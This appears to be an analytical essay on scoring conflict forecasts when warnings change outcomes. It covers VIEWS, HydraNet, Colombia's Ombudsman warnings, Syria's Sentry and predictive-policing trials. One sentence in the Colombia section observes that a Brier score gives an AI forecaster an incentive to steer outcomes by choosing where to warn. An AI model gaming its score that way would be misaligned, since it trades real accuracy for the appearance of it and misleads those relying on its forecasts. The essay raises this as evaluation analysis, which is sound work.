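| Information in the model | AUC, all cases | AUC, after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In countries that have long been at peace, all of the model's skill comes from the news, and three measures of past violence predict conflict barely better than guessing. When the model is judged on all cases together, the news seems to add nothing to those three measures.

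The risk that a conflict starts again is close to 40% in the first month after it stops. The monthly risk falls to about 0.5% after two years and about 0.2% after ten. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem".

Easy cases can account for much of a forecaster's overall score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 10,000 peaceful country-months, of which 800 come just after fighting has stopped and carry a 40% risk of a new outbreak, while the other 9,200 carry a 0.5% risk. There would be about 320 outbreaks in the first group and 46 in the second, an overall rate of 3.7%, close to the 3.8% in Mueller and Rauh's data. A forecaster who knew only which countries had just stopped fighting, and warned about all of them, would have a hit rate of 87%, a false alarm rate of 5% and an AUC of 0.91. Among countries with a long peace,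 the same forecaster would have an AUC of 0.50.

Mueller and Rauh point out that most policymakers already know that a country just out of a war may return to it. A warning before a first outbreak is more useful, because preventing that outbreak also prevents the relapses that often follow. Their model does very well on these harder cases, with an AUC of 0.79, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.71 to 0.86). For forecasts a year ahead, the AUC is 0.96 over all cases and 0.73 for the hard ones.

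Even a good ranking produces many false alarms when the risk is this low. In 10,000 country-months with a 0.2% risk, there are 20 outbreaks. An AUC of 0.79 is compatible with catching 14 of them at a false alarm rate of 25%, or about 180 warnings for each outbreak caught. The model also missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, it signalled a high risk long before anyone died. A test of one-month forecasts counts those early warnings as false alarms, but they would have been useful to anyone planning slow preventive work.

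Mueller and Rauh added data on political institutions, infant mortality, conflicts in neighbouring countries and the prices of 60 commodities to forecasts based on conflict history and news, and found no consistent improvement. Commodity prices are important in research on what causes conflict, so a factor can help cause wars and still be of little use for predicting where the next one will start.

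### VIEWS, HydraNet and the choice of score

VIEWS forecasts at a much finer scale. Its developers tested the 2020 version on the years 2016 to 2018, month by month, for each of its 55-kilometre squares in Africa. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (Von der Maase, 2025) used the same test for HydraNet, a neural network that learns to continue a sequence of monthly maps of conflict deaths. Its only inputs are past deaths from fighting that involves a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians.

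The main score in this comparison is average precision. An evaluator gradually lowers the warning threshold, records the share of warnings so far that were correct each time a new correct warning appears, and averages those shares. Higher scores are better, and random guessing scores roughly the share of cases with violence, which is about 0.005 here.

| Kind of violence | System | Average precision | AUC | Brier score |
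|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a state | VIEWS 2020 | 0.272 | 0.921 | 0.005 |
| | HydraNet | 0.304 | 0.907 | 0.009 |
| Between other armed groups | VIEWS 2020 | 0.047 | 0.894 | 0.002 |
| | HydraNet | 0.134 | 0.929 | 0.004 |
| Against civilians | VIEWS 2020 | 0.138 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| | HydraNet | 0.162 | 0.884 | 0.007 |

HydraNet outperforms VIEWS on average precision, the measure von der Maase tuned it for, but VIEWS has the better Brier score for all three kinds of violence and the better AUC for two. Von der Maase's description of HydraNet as state of the art on all tasks therefore holds only for average precision. If about 0.5% of cases are violent, forecasting zero risk for every square gives a Brier score of 0.005, which is better than HydraNet's 0.009 for violence involving a state. HydraNet seems to be good at identifying dangerous squares but poor at estimating how dangerous they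 are. Its training gave extra weight to rare violent cases, which may have inflated its probabilities. An agency could still use it to list the fifty most worrying places, but its probabilities are too unreliable for a ministry that sends teams when risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they are made. HydraNet's average precision for violence involving a state falls from about 0.6 at the start of the 36 months to below 0.25 at the end. The test ended in 2018, so these figures don't measure current performance.

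A more recent system, ShapeFinder, searches the historical record for episodes whose shape in space and time resembles the current one and forecasts from what happened next. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) reports that it beats the VIEWS ensemble. For example, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares and ShapeFinder in each of 8, while 7 squares actually had that many. Schincariol attributes the VIEWS error to blurring past violence into the surrounding squares, which is plausible because the VIEWS forecast looks much like the previous year's map. But the maps would look the same if patrols had prevented violence in 12 of the squares where VIEWS forecast it.

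### Forecasting a range of death tolls

VIEWS asked entrants in its 2023/24 prediction challenge for whole probability distributions because the same expected toll can come from different risks. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths may mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and a government would prepare very differently for the two. Hegre and colleagues describe 24 models from 13 teams, including the one behind conflictforecast.org. Entrants forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, by country worldwide and by grid square in Africa and the Middle East. They forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which had not yet happened, using data up to April 2024.

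The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, *y* is the actual number of deaths, and the bracket equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "will there be at most *x* deaths?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over every possible *x*.

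The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, but as with the Brier score, reporting their true beliefs gives forecasters the best expected score only if the forecast does not change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a country a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 1,000. That forecast scores 250 either way (lower is better). A second forecaster, who is certain of peace, scores 0 if there are no deaths and 1,000 if there are 1,000, for an average of 500. Now suppose mediators act on the first forecaster's warning and cut the chance of 1,000 deaths to 10%. The first forecaster still scores 250, but the second now averages 100.

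Simple benchmarks are hard to beat. In the preceding VIEWS competition, on changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. In the new challenge, the strongest benchmark, Conflictology, uses a country's monthly death tolls over the past year as the range of possible future tolls. PRIO reported that in February 2025, partway through the live test, Conflictology ranked ahead of every competing team for both countries and squares.

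The no-change benchmark shows how much a single war can affect a score. For 2023, Hegre and colleagues give it a CRPS of 679, compared with about 54 for forecasting zero deaths everywhere and 50 for Conflictology. The gap is probably due to Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was extremely deadly in the autumn of 2022. The benchmark projected October's death toll through 2023, but the African Union brokered a truce at the start of November. The benchmark's error therefore includes any deaths the mediators prevented, but an accuracy score can't be used to determine how many there were.

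Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, one of the competing teams, have since published a fuller evaluation, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2026). Their models first estimate whether a square will see any deaths, and then how many. On the test years 2018 to 2023, the models beat benchmarks based on conflict history, including ones like Conflictology, with very few exceptions. The margins look tiny, partly because fewer than 0.4% of squares have any deaths in an average month. The team uses simulated data to argue that small differences in score can reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality.

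They find a much clearer advantage when they look only at countries and years with some violence. It makes sense to care most about those cases, but selecting them by outcome favors a forecaster who exaggerates everywhere, because the comparison leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out any place where a warning led to action that prevented every death.

*Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lists possible sequences of future states, such as "peace, peace, war", and aims to include the true sequence with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method rearranges blocks of a country's history to see how unusual a proposed future would be. The guarantee depends on the future following the same pattern as the past, and a new response to warnings could break that pattern. The paper treats countries whose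 history contains only one state as a special case. A country that has always been at peace is still a hard case because its history offers nothing to rearrange.

### What the models know about prevention

All these tests compare a forecast with the deaths that occurred, and none of the models uses a systematic record of preventive action. HydraNet and ShapeFinder use only past deaths. Mittermaier and colleagues add geography, natural resources, population, climate and some economic data. VIEWS 2020 also included protests and political institutions. According to Mueller and Rauh, recording prevention would be difficult because nobody measures it quantitatively outside countries with a history of conflict.

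Mueller and Rauh's model uses news coverage, grouped into 30 topics, to forecast conflict. One topic covers peace agreements and talks, and a lot of news on it tends to raise the forecast risk. They suggest that this is because countries need peace agreements only after serious fighting. The pattern helps the model forecast, but it doesn't show whether mediation makes countries safer. A ministry that read it as causal could wrongly conclude that mediation increases the risk of conflict and stop mediating.

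None of these systems publishes a separate forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. Gleditsch argues that forecasters should move toward such forecasts. He says that a claim about what a policy will achieve is itself a prediction. Since outcomes depend on what governments decide, he says, forecasters could set out several scenarios and consider how likely each decision is. That would be close to a conditional forecast, except that the forecaster would also predict which action people will take.

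Mueller and Rauh warn that publishing forecasts may change what local and foreign actors believe, but they did not try to measure the effect. The VIEWS team cannot easily measure it either, because it doesn't know who many of its users are. PRIO reports that in 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS datasets over 5,500 times from a single UN data platform. PRIO rated the project's effect on how organisations allocate resources as "moderate", although it seldom learns how they use the forecasts.

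### How large the distortion is

Some would say that the effect of warnings on outcomes hardly matters in practice, because governments seldom act on warnings. Researchers and practitioners have long complained of a gap between warning and response. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told UN headquarters that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsi on a large scale. Headquarters forbade him to raid the arms caches the informant had revealed, and the genocide began three months later. If most warnings go unheeded, outcomes are close to what they would have been without a warning, and ordinary accuracy scores are nearly right.

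The size of the effect is easy to work out for the ministry's districts. If officials act on a share *a* of warnings, chosen at random, and each response lowers the risk by a share *e*, then a no-action risk *p* becomes

*p*(1 − *ae*).

If the risk of an outbreak is 60% without action and sending a team halves it, acting on one warning in ten lowers the outbreak rate from 60% to 57%. A 60% forecast then incurs a calibration penalty of 0.03², or 0.0009, in the Brier score, and an evaluator would need around 1,000 independent warnings for the three-point gap to reach two standard errors. If officials acted on every warning, the penalty would be 0.09, a hundred times as large for ten times as much response. A distortion that is negligible today could therefore become serious fairly quickly as officials act on more warnings.

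A system's own warnings cannot distort the results of a backtest, because nobody could have acted on them at the time. For example, nobody in 2016 could act on a forecast that HydraNet made years later. Only live tests carry that risk, such as the final year of the VIEWS challenge, when the entrants' forecasts were on a public dashboard from July 2024. Live tests are also the best protection against leakage, so evaluators who use them for that reason have to accept the risk that people will respond to the forecasts.

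Training data already reflect decades of mediation, aid and peacekeeping, but this doesn't automatically make a forecast wrong. The no-action risk is the risk if nobody responds to the warning, so it already includes the effect of any prevention that would have happened anyway. A model trained on data from periods with peacekeepers can estimate this risk well as long as the peacekeepers stay. Errors appear when these existing efforts change, for example if donors take a low forecast as proof that a mission is no longer needed and close it down.

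Past prevention probably affects outcomes most in countries with recent violence, where conflict is easier to forecast. Peacekeeping is concentrated in these countries, so peacekeepers and mediators were often already working to reduce the risk when it stood at nearly 40% in the month after a conflict. Countries with a long peace get less of this attention and are the hardest to forecast, but their outcomes are probably closer to what would happen without any prevention.

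These are also the countries where governments would learn something new from a good warning, and where prevented outbreaks would be hardest to detect in the scores. In the example with 20 outbreaks in 10,000 country-months, suppose that acting on the warnings prevented a quarter of the 14 outbreaks that the model caught. The hit rate would fall from 70% to 64%, and an AUC calculated from that single threshold would drop by about 0.03. Mueller and Rauh's confidence interval for the hard cases is five times as wide as that drop, so an evaluator would most likely miss both the distortion and the prevented outbreaks.

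It is reasonable to assume that a system's own warnings had no effect on the scores published so far for backtests, and probably only a small effect on those for live forecasts. The estimate for live forecasts is based on an impression of how governments behave, not a count of their decisions, and it will become less reliable as forecasts start to trigger action directly. For example, the protocol that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is developing with VIEWS could strengthen the response to warnings enough to distort the scores. If the agency logs each forecast with the action it triggered, evaluators will have the record they need to correct for this.

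## Field evaluations of warnings that were acted on

Colombia has the fullest known record of warnings paired with the action that followed, although people, not a model, write the warnings. Since 2001, analysts at the Ombudsman's office, the state body that defends citizens' rights, have warned the authorities of likely attacks on civilians. They name a place, a likely perpetrator and a kind of violence but give no probability, so an evaluator can't calculate a Brier score. But investigators later reviewed dozens of the warnings individually and recorded what officials did and what happened next.

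### From Mapiripán to Bojayá

In 1997 paramilitaries massacred civilians in Mapiripán, Colombia, and several senior officials later faced charges for failing to respond to earlier warnings. The Ombudsman's office set up its early warning system in response, with money from USAID, the US aid agency. *Evaluation of Colombia's Early Warning System* (Chernick, Burgerman and Rojas, 2004), written for USAID, describes how the system worked. A field analyst who heard of a threat checked it with at least three sources. Analysts in Bogotá then compared it with the area's history before the office issued anything.

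The warnings were public at first. On 24 April 2002 the office issued one for the area around Bojayá, in Chocó department, where people had seen about 300 paramilitaries approaching. Eight days later, FARC guerrillas fighting the paramilitaries fired a gas cylinder that hit a church and killed 119 people sheltering inside.

The public asked why nobody had acted, and officials worried they could be prosecuted for ignoring a public warning. In November 2002 the government put a committee in charge of the response, with members from the army, police, intelligence service and civilian agencies. From then on, the Ombudsman's office sent the committee confidential "risk reports", and the committee decided whether to raise each one to an official early warning. Either way, it passed the report to local authorities with recommendations. This took 21 days on average.

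### One count, two names

Chernick and colleagues used the Ombudsman's own data and counted a warning as a success if the violation it described did not occur within three months. By that measure, 52 of 93 warnings counted as successes in 2002 and 47 of 84 in 2003, or 56% in each year. They concluded that the system had "successfully prevented many massive violations".

A critic of the analysts could call the same 47 cases false alarms, which would make 56% of the warnings in 2003 wrong. (This is a share of warnings, not the false alarm rate, which would also require a count of quiet places without a warning.) The two totals are equally consistent with both descriptions.

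Chernick and colleagues concede that other factors may explain why a violation did not occur. They lean towards counting these cases as successes, partly because they think it "practically impossible" for a false alert to pass so many checks. But the checks establish that a threat is credible, which is much weaker than establishing that an attack will follow. If each of the 84 threats had a 44% chance of leading to violence regardless of any response, all 84 reports could have been sound and about 47 of the threats would still not have led to violence.

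The equal percentages also don't support their conclusion that the new committee had not made the system more effective. Violence across the country was falling from its 2002 peak, and the mix of warnings may have changed too, so prevention could have improved or worsened even though the percentage stayed at 56%.

The evaluation recommended raising the success rate to between 65% and 75% by 2006. The Ombudsman's office could have reached that target without protecting anyone, by issuing more reports about places where nothing was likely to happen. With 40 more such reports in 2003, 87 of 124 would have been successes, or 70%. Not issuing reports about the most dangerous towns would also have raised the rate. A Brier score gives an AI forecaster the same incentive to steer, except that the office would gain by choosing where to warn.

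Chernick and colleagues thought their measure had the advantage of not depending on the unpredictable course of the war. Yet they attributed a lower success rate in three departments to the intensity of the fighting there. By the same reasoning, a local ceasefire would raise the success rate even if officials ignored every warning.

### Somewhere between 44% and 100%

It is possible to work out exactly how much the 2003 total reveals about the no-action rate, the share of the 84 places that would have seen violence if nobody had acted on the reports. Assume that action never causes violence. Then the 37 places that saw violations would have seen them without action too. Of the other 47, any number from none to all might have. The no-action rate is therefore at least

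37/84 = 44%

and at most

(37 + 47)/84 = 100%.

At the lower end of the range, the responses prevented nothing, and at the upper end they prevented 47 violations and every report was right. The record fits both equally well. The 2002 figures give the same range, since 41 of 93 is also 44%, and more years of totals would not narrow it.

The range also widens as the record gets more peaceful. If the office had met the 75% target, the no-action rate could have been anywhere from 25% to 100%.

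Knowing where nobody acted narrows the range, because the outcome in those places is what would have happened without action. If 20 of the 47 quiet places had received no response, the warnings could not have prevented anything there, so the upper limit would drop to 64/84, or 76%.

The case files include a warning about Bojayá that the army did not act on. The predicted violence occurred, so the warning was a true hit. In January 2002 the office warned about Cravo Norte, a town in the department of Arauca where paramilitaries had posted threatening signs. The army withdrew in March and the authorities did nothing else. Chernick and colleagues found no further violations and recorded a "successful outcome", but there had been no response that could have prevented violence. It is also uncertain whether there were no further violations, because their entry for the next warning about Cravo Norte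 lists three disappearances on 16 March, within three months of the first warning, though perhaps not of the kind it described.

An evaluator can't sort all 84 cases this way, because local officials had no duty to tell the committee what they had done. In Arauca, at least, the committee's advice seems to have made little difference. The committee received ten reports from Arauca after November 2002, and only three had a quiet outcome. In one of those three, the committee had merely told the authorities to carry on as before.

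The assumption that action never causes violence is doubtful too. Soldiers and police sent to a threatened village cannot stay permanently. After they leave, according to Chernick and colleagues, armed groups generally return and punish residents for having invited them. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Military Policing Program in Colombia* also gives experimental evidence, from a trial in Cali, that security operations can do harm. If responses provoked 10 of the 37 violations in 2003, the lower limit on the no-action rate would drop from 44% to 32%. If responses could have provoked any number of the violations, the totals are compatible with any no-action rate from 0 to 100%.

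### Twenty-nine reports that the committee raised

It looks more informative to compare the reports by whether the committee raised them to official early warnings. In 2003 it raised 29 of the 84, and violations followed 10 of them. Violations followed 27 of the 55 it did not raise. Chernick and colleagues took this as a sign that the system works better when the authorities pay more attention.

The gap is 15 percentage points (34% against 49%), but its standard error is

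√(0.345 × 0.655/29 + 0.491 × 0.509/55) = 0.11.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 36 points fewer violations after an official warning to 7 points more. If raising a report made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, an evaluator would need about 175 reports in each group, or roughly four years of reports at the 2003 rate.

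More reports would not make the two groups comparable, however. The committee was more likely to raise a report when its members could confirm the threat and thought it imminent. Those places were probably more dangerous to begin with, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of an official warning. But the army and police could most easily confirm threats where they already had people, and those places may have been safer. In July 2004 the committee declined to raise a report about Medio Atrato, in Chocó, because so many warnings were already in force nearby. Decisions like that put dangerous places in the group without official warnings and make the warnings look more effective than they are.

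Timing also distorts the comparison. In five cases in Arauca, major violations came within four days of the report, long before the committee would normally have met, so its later decisions could not have affected them. Statistical adjustment might deal with some of these differences, but analysts would need to know why the committee raised some reports and not others, and the committee had no written criteria.

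It is also unclear what an official warning added. The usual recommendation was that the governor call a meeting of the department's security council, and the committee often gave the same advice when it didn't raise a report to an official warning. Most local officials the evaluators asked could not explain the difference between a report and a warning.

Chernick and colleagues then examined the departments of Arauca, Chocó and Norte de Santander. They checked the Ombudsman's data against press archives, interviews and the database of CINEP, an independent Jesuit research organisation, and found no significant discrepancies. In these three departments, however, official warnings no longer had an advantage.

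| Reports followed by violations | Raised to an official warning | Not raised |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country, 2003 | 10 of 29 (34%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |
| Three departments, November 2002 to July 2004 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Same departments, counted from the case tables | 8 of 14 (57%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The last two rows differ because the case tables include follow-up notes to earlier warnings. The tables also include eight cases whose outcome was unclear or not yet known. In both rows, the difference is in the opposite direction from the national figures, but there are too few cases to refute those figures. The confidence interval for the middle row runs from 34 points fewer violations after an official warning to 42 points more. The national gap is well within this range, and the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

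### One mass violation or dozens

The vice president's office, by contrast, reported that between November 2002 and mid-2004 the committee had dealt with 106 risk reports, and that mass violations had occurred in only one place, Sabaletas, in the municipality of Buenaventura. On that count, the success rate was 99%. In roughly the same period, Chernick and colleagues found violations in 16 of the 28 cases they studied in three departments alone.

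Most of the difference comes from what each side counted as a violation. The Ombudsman's office used 12 categories, including massacres, forced displacement, forced recruitment, landmines, selective killings and restrictions on movement. Each side also had an interest in its own definition. The vice president's office sat on the committee responsible for the response, so few recorded violations reflected well on it. For the Ombudsman's office, violations after a report suggested that its analysts had been right.

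A broad definition makes a warning easier to fulfil. In June 2002 the Ombudsman's office warned that fighting endangered civilians in four municipalities of Arauca and across all of its plains. Police figures show that at least 19 killings probably related to the conflict took place in the department every month from January 2002 to March 2004. Some violation was therefore almost certain to follow, and a warning that covered so much of the department added little information to the previous month's figures. Mueller and Rauh's model could make this easy kind of forecast from conflict history alone.

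Evaluators also have to decide where one case ends and the next begins. In February 2002 paramilitaries threatened demonstrators in the town of Tame. Police protected the demonstrators, the governor negotiated an end to their strike, and none of them were harmed, so the case counts as a success. Two weeks later the office issued a follow-up about threats to local officials who had supported the demonstrators. By mid-March there had been 11 targeted killings, so that case counts as a failure. If the evaluators had treated the two as one case, they would not have recorded a success.

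There was a similar dispute over geography. On 15 June 2004 the FARC killed 34 coca pickers at La Gabarra, in Norte de Santander, in the worst massacre of that year. The Ombudsman's office had issued a report on the municipality of El Tarra that did not name La Gabarra. The office and the committee disagreed about which area the report covered, so whether the massacre counted as a hit or a miss depended on whose interpretation was used.

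### Killing people one at a time

Definitions matter even more when perpetrators adapt to them. Human rights groups in Colombia generally count the killing of three or more people together as a massacre. By 2004 the Ombudsman's office and other organisations had noticed armed groups killing three or more people separately, over days or weeks. Official statistics recorded these deaths as ordinary homicides. Chernick and colleagues thought the separate killings appeared to be one way the armed groups had adjusted to human rights policies and monitoring.

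Suppose an analyst warns that paramilitaries will massacre five people in a village. Patrols arrive, and the paramilitaries instead kill the five one by one over a fortnight. An evaluator who counts massacres will record either a successful prevention or a false alarm, even though the warning changed only the form of the violence.

The Ombudsman's office reduced the problem by counting these serial killings as a separate category. In the first four months of 2004, they accounted for 11.5% of the violations that prompted its reports, compared with 9.6% for massacres. A count of massacres alone could have shown no violence in Saravena, another town in Arauca, from May to August 2003, when targeted killings claimed 12, 4, 15 and 10 victims in successive months.

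It is unknown how much of the change the warnings caused. Armed groups had other reasons to avoid spectacular attacks, including a larger army and police presence and, for the paramilitaries, peace talks with the government. The risk reports were confidential from November 2002, so the groups are more likely to have reacted to patrols and publicity than to the text of a report. An evaluator can check for this kind of substitution by counting all conflict deaths in the area over a longer period, as well as the event described in the warning.

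### What the office reports now

The Ombudsman's office still issues warnings, which now go to the interior ministry. A commission led by the ministry coordinates the response. Instead of recording only whether a violation occurred, the office's follow-up reports judge how the risk has changed and how far the authorities have carried out its recommendations. The Defensoría del Pueblo's *Sistema de Alertas Tempranas*, a summary that the office (to give it its Spanish name) produced in 2023, gives these national figures:

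| Warned risks | Share | Compliance with 4,000 recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | 1% | High | 1% |
| Unchanged | 65% | Medium | 20% |
| Tending to get worse | 32% | Low | 56% |
| | | None at all | 1% |

The compliance figures add up to only 78%, but they suggest that officials seldom took much of the recommended action. This is bad for civilians, but it makes the forecasts easier to assess, as with other unheeded warnings.

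The 56% and 1% figures measure success differently, so they don't show that the success rate has collapsed. A town where nobody attacks for three months counts as a success by the 2004 method, but the office may still judge that the risk there is unchanged. The office is also assessing its own warnings, and it has a reason to be slow to declare a danger over, since an attack soon afterwards would be embarrassing. The two halves of the table also don't show whether officials complied in the few cases where the risk eased.

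Some recent follow-ups assess both compliance with a warning's recommendations and whether the danger continued. In three of them, compliance was low and the danger persisted or grew. They cover part of Caquetá, in the Defensoría del Pueblo's *Informe de Seguimiento* (2026); three municipalities in Cauca between August 2022 and July 2025, in its *Informe de seguimiento de la Alerta Temprana No. 020-2022*; and the town of Silvia, in its *Informe de seguimiento correspondiente a la Alerta Temprana No. 024-23*. These three are not a representative sample. Their findings are consistent with inaction letting the danger grow, but also with recommendations that would not have helped even if followed.

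Officials also act on some parts of a warning more than others. The Colombian government's implementation of the 11 recommendations in a warning about the 2025–26 elections ranged from 0% to 65%, according to The Bogotá Post's *Colombia’s Ombudsman warns government not acting sufficiently to safeguard elections*. An evaluator who recorded only whether the government "acted" would lose most of that information.

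Late responses cause a different problem. The *Informe de seguimiento Alertas Tempranas emitidas por la Defensoría del Pueblo* (2026), from the Unidad para las Víctimas, the state agency for victims of the conflict, examines a warning about former fighters who signed the peace agreement. It finds that institutions prioritize responding to past events over early prevention. If officials act mainly after an attack, the places with the most action will also have the most violence, and a careless evaluator might conclude that the action caused the violence. Evaluators need the date of each response to avoid that mistake.

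*Análisis sobre la atención a las Alertas Tempranas (AT) en el gobierno* (Corzo Villamizar, 2024) still uses the older method of counting how many warnings were followed by violence. It counts 63 warnings between August 2022 and March 2024, and 31 letters in which the Ombudsman's office recorded that events it had warned about had occurred. If each letter matches a different one of those warnings, violence followed 49% of them, close to the 44% for 2002 and 2003. Neither percentage measures what the state's response achieved, but Chernick and colleagues interpreted the cases without violence as successful prevention, while Corzo Villamizar interprets each case with violence as a failure by the state.

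The same places also appear repeatedly in the warnings. A list of warnings by the Defensoría del Pueblo includes La Salina and Sácama, two small municipalities in Casanare, in 2018, 2020 and 2021. *Escalada terrorista en Casanare* (Alvarado Ríos, 2026) reports that the office warned about them again in November 2026. All four warnings concern one lasting danger, so an evaluator who treats them as independent tests of the analysts' skill will be too confident in the result.

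### Sirens in Syria

Much of the difficulty in Colombia is that a good response to a warning prevents the event. Sentry, an automated system that warned civilians in northwest Syria of air strikes, mostly avoids this problem. *Hala Systems* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023), a case study produced in collaboration with the programme that funded it, describes how Sentry works. Acoustic sensors, human observers with a phone app, and searches of news and social media supply reports of aircraft. When several credible reports agree, algorithms estimate the likely target and time of arrival. The system then sets off sirens and sends warnings by radio and social media, giving people eight minutes or more to take cover.

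In hospitals, a yellow light means that an aircraft is within 25 to 50 kilometres, and a red light means that the hospital itself is probably the target. Staff can then move patients to safety. Taking shelter does not stop the aircraft, so the strike usually happens anyway, and an evaluator can compare its place and time with the prediction even if everyone heeded the warning. Strikes that came without a warning count as misses.

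The separation isn't perfect, because the air force could also follow the public warnings and change its targets or fly decoy missions to wear people down. But such reactions probably distort the record much less than a patrol that keeps an armed group out of a village does.

Sentry's forecasts can be checked, but that doesn't show how many people they saved. Hala Systems, the company that makes Sentry, claims it reduced casualties by 20 to 27%. Hale and colleagues count reduced casualties among its benefits and rate the balance of benefits and costs as "very good", although they describe the evidence on its wider value as incomplete. Local partners unanimously told them that the alarms were faster and more reliable than anything the partners had used before. These accounts make some reduction in casualties plausible, but a specific percentage requires an estimate of how many people the same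 strikes would have hurt without Sentry.

One way to get such an estimate is to compare towns with and without the system. Suppose ten strikes on towns without Sentry kill or injure 100 people, and ten strikes on towns with it kill or injure 76. That is a reduction of 24%, in the middle of the company's range. But if a fifth of the residents of the Sentry towns had already fled, the strikes there would have killed or injured only about 80 people even without the sirens. The sirens would then have reduced casualties by only 5%. The comparison could instead understate the sirens' effect if the company installed them where the bombing was heaviest.

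Comparing the same town before and after Sentry's installation has similar problems, since the weapons, the targets and the number of people present all change during a war. Volunteers with walkie-talkies were also already setting off sirens by hand before Sentry, so the comparison would measure only what Sentry added to those warnings.

It might be better to compare strikes that Sentry warned about with strikes in the same town that it missed. Observers probably miss more aircraft at night, when people are at home instead of in crowded markets, so an evaluator would still have to match strikes by time of day, type of weapon and number of people nearby before attributing the remaining difference to the warning.

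Sentry's advantage also depends on forecasting strikes instead of deaths. Suppose a system such as VIEWS correctly forecast that 100 people would die without sirens, and sirens cut the toll to 75. The forecast would look a third too high, even though every bomb fell as expected. For Colombia, analysts could separately record whether an armed group reached a town and whether it harmed anyone there. The first record might remain a fair test of the warning if the authorities respond by evacuating residents, but it won't if they send troops who keep the group away.

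## Randomised trials of forecasts and responses

Colombia's committee would have learned far more from its 84 reports in 2003 if it had chosen at random which ones to act on. Random selection makes the places with and without a response alike on average, even in ways that nobody records. Outcomes in the places without a response show how accurate the warnings were, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows what the response achieved.

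Suppose the ministry has 200 districts with a forecast of 60% and sends teams to 100 of them, chosen at random.

| True situation | Outbreaks in 100 districts without a team | Outbreaks in 100 districts with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast right, teams halve the risk | 60 | 30 |
| Forecast too high, teams have no effect | 30 | 30 |
| Forecast right, teams have no effect | 60 | 60 |
| Forecast too high, teams double the risk | 30 | 60 |

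When the ministry sent teams everywhere, the top two situations produced identical records. The ministry can now distinguish them by looking at the districts without a team. With 100 districts in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the outbreak rate without a team and 13 percentage points for the effect of a team.

The ministry could instead randomly choose which warnings its officials see. Suppose officials would send teams to 40 of 100 such districts on their own information and to 90 if they saw the warnings, and that the risk of an outbreak is 60% without a team and 30% with one. There would then be 48 outbreaks per 100 districts without warnings and 33 with them, so the warnings would prevent 15. Sending teams to every district would prevent 30 compared with sending none. The risk without warnings is 48% rather than 60% because officials would send some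 teams anyway. Randomising warnings therefore measures how much the forecasts add to what officials would already do. To measure the effect of the teams themselves, the ministry would have to randomise which districts receive them.

### An algorithm against analysts in Los Angeles

The closest trial of an automated forecaster comes from policing. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm that forecast burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in three Los Angeles police divisions. It combines each location's usual crime rate with a temporary rise in risk after each crime, an idea borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks.

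Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst separately marked boxes of 150 by 150 metres, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew which one they had. The trial covered 510 days.

The map not drawn each day served as a withheld forecast. In Southwest Division, 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986) fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, compared with 3.9% (38 of 981) on days when they had the algorithm's. Patrols sent to the algorithm's boxes may have changed which crimes occurred there on the algorithm's days. They mostly did not affect crime in the boxes on the analyst's days, although about 9% of the boxes overlapped and officers patrolled those anyway. Mohler and colleagues expected patrols to lower the algorithm's measured accuracy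 in this way. But the counts are small, and chance would produce a gap at least this large almost four times in ten.

Police in Kent, England, received neither the algorithm's map nor the analyst's, so their response could not have affected the scores. Over 58 days, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone, compared with 6.8% for the analyst's, and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 4.0%. This is good evidence that the algorithm forecast better than the analyst.

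There is much less evidence that the algorithm reduced crime. The headline 7.4% fall comes from comparing the number of crimes each day with the minutes officers spent in the algorithm's boxes. The lottery determined whose boxes officers visited, but not how long they spent there. Officers went when they had time, and they have less time on days with many crimes, so more crime may have led to less patrolling, rather than more patrolling leading to less crime.

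The lottery allows a comparison between algorithm days and analyst days. Southwest had 981 crimes on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. Foothill had 346 on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Officers patrolled on both kinds of day, so this result doesn't show that the patrols were useless. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts to police.

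A ministry with two conflict forecasters could copy this design by drawing lots each period to decide whose list of districts its teams visit. The number of teams would stay the same. An evaluator could score each forecaster on the districts that only it had flagged, during periods when the teams were following the other list. The periods would have to be long enough for the effects of one set of visits to fade before the next set began.

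### Shooting victims in Chicago

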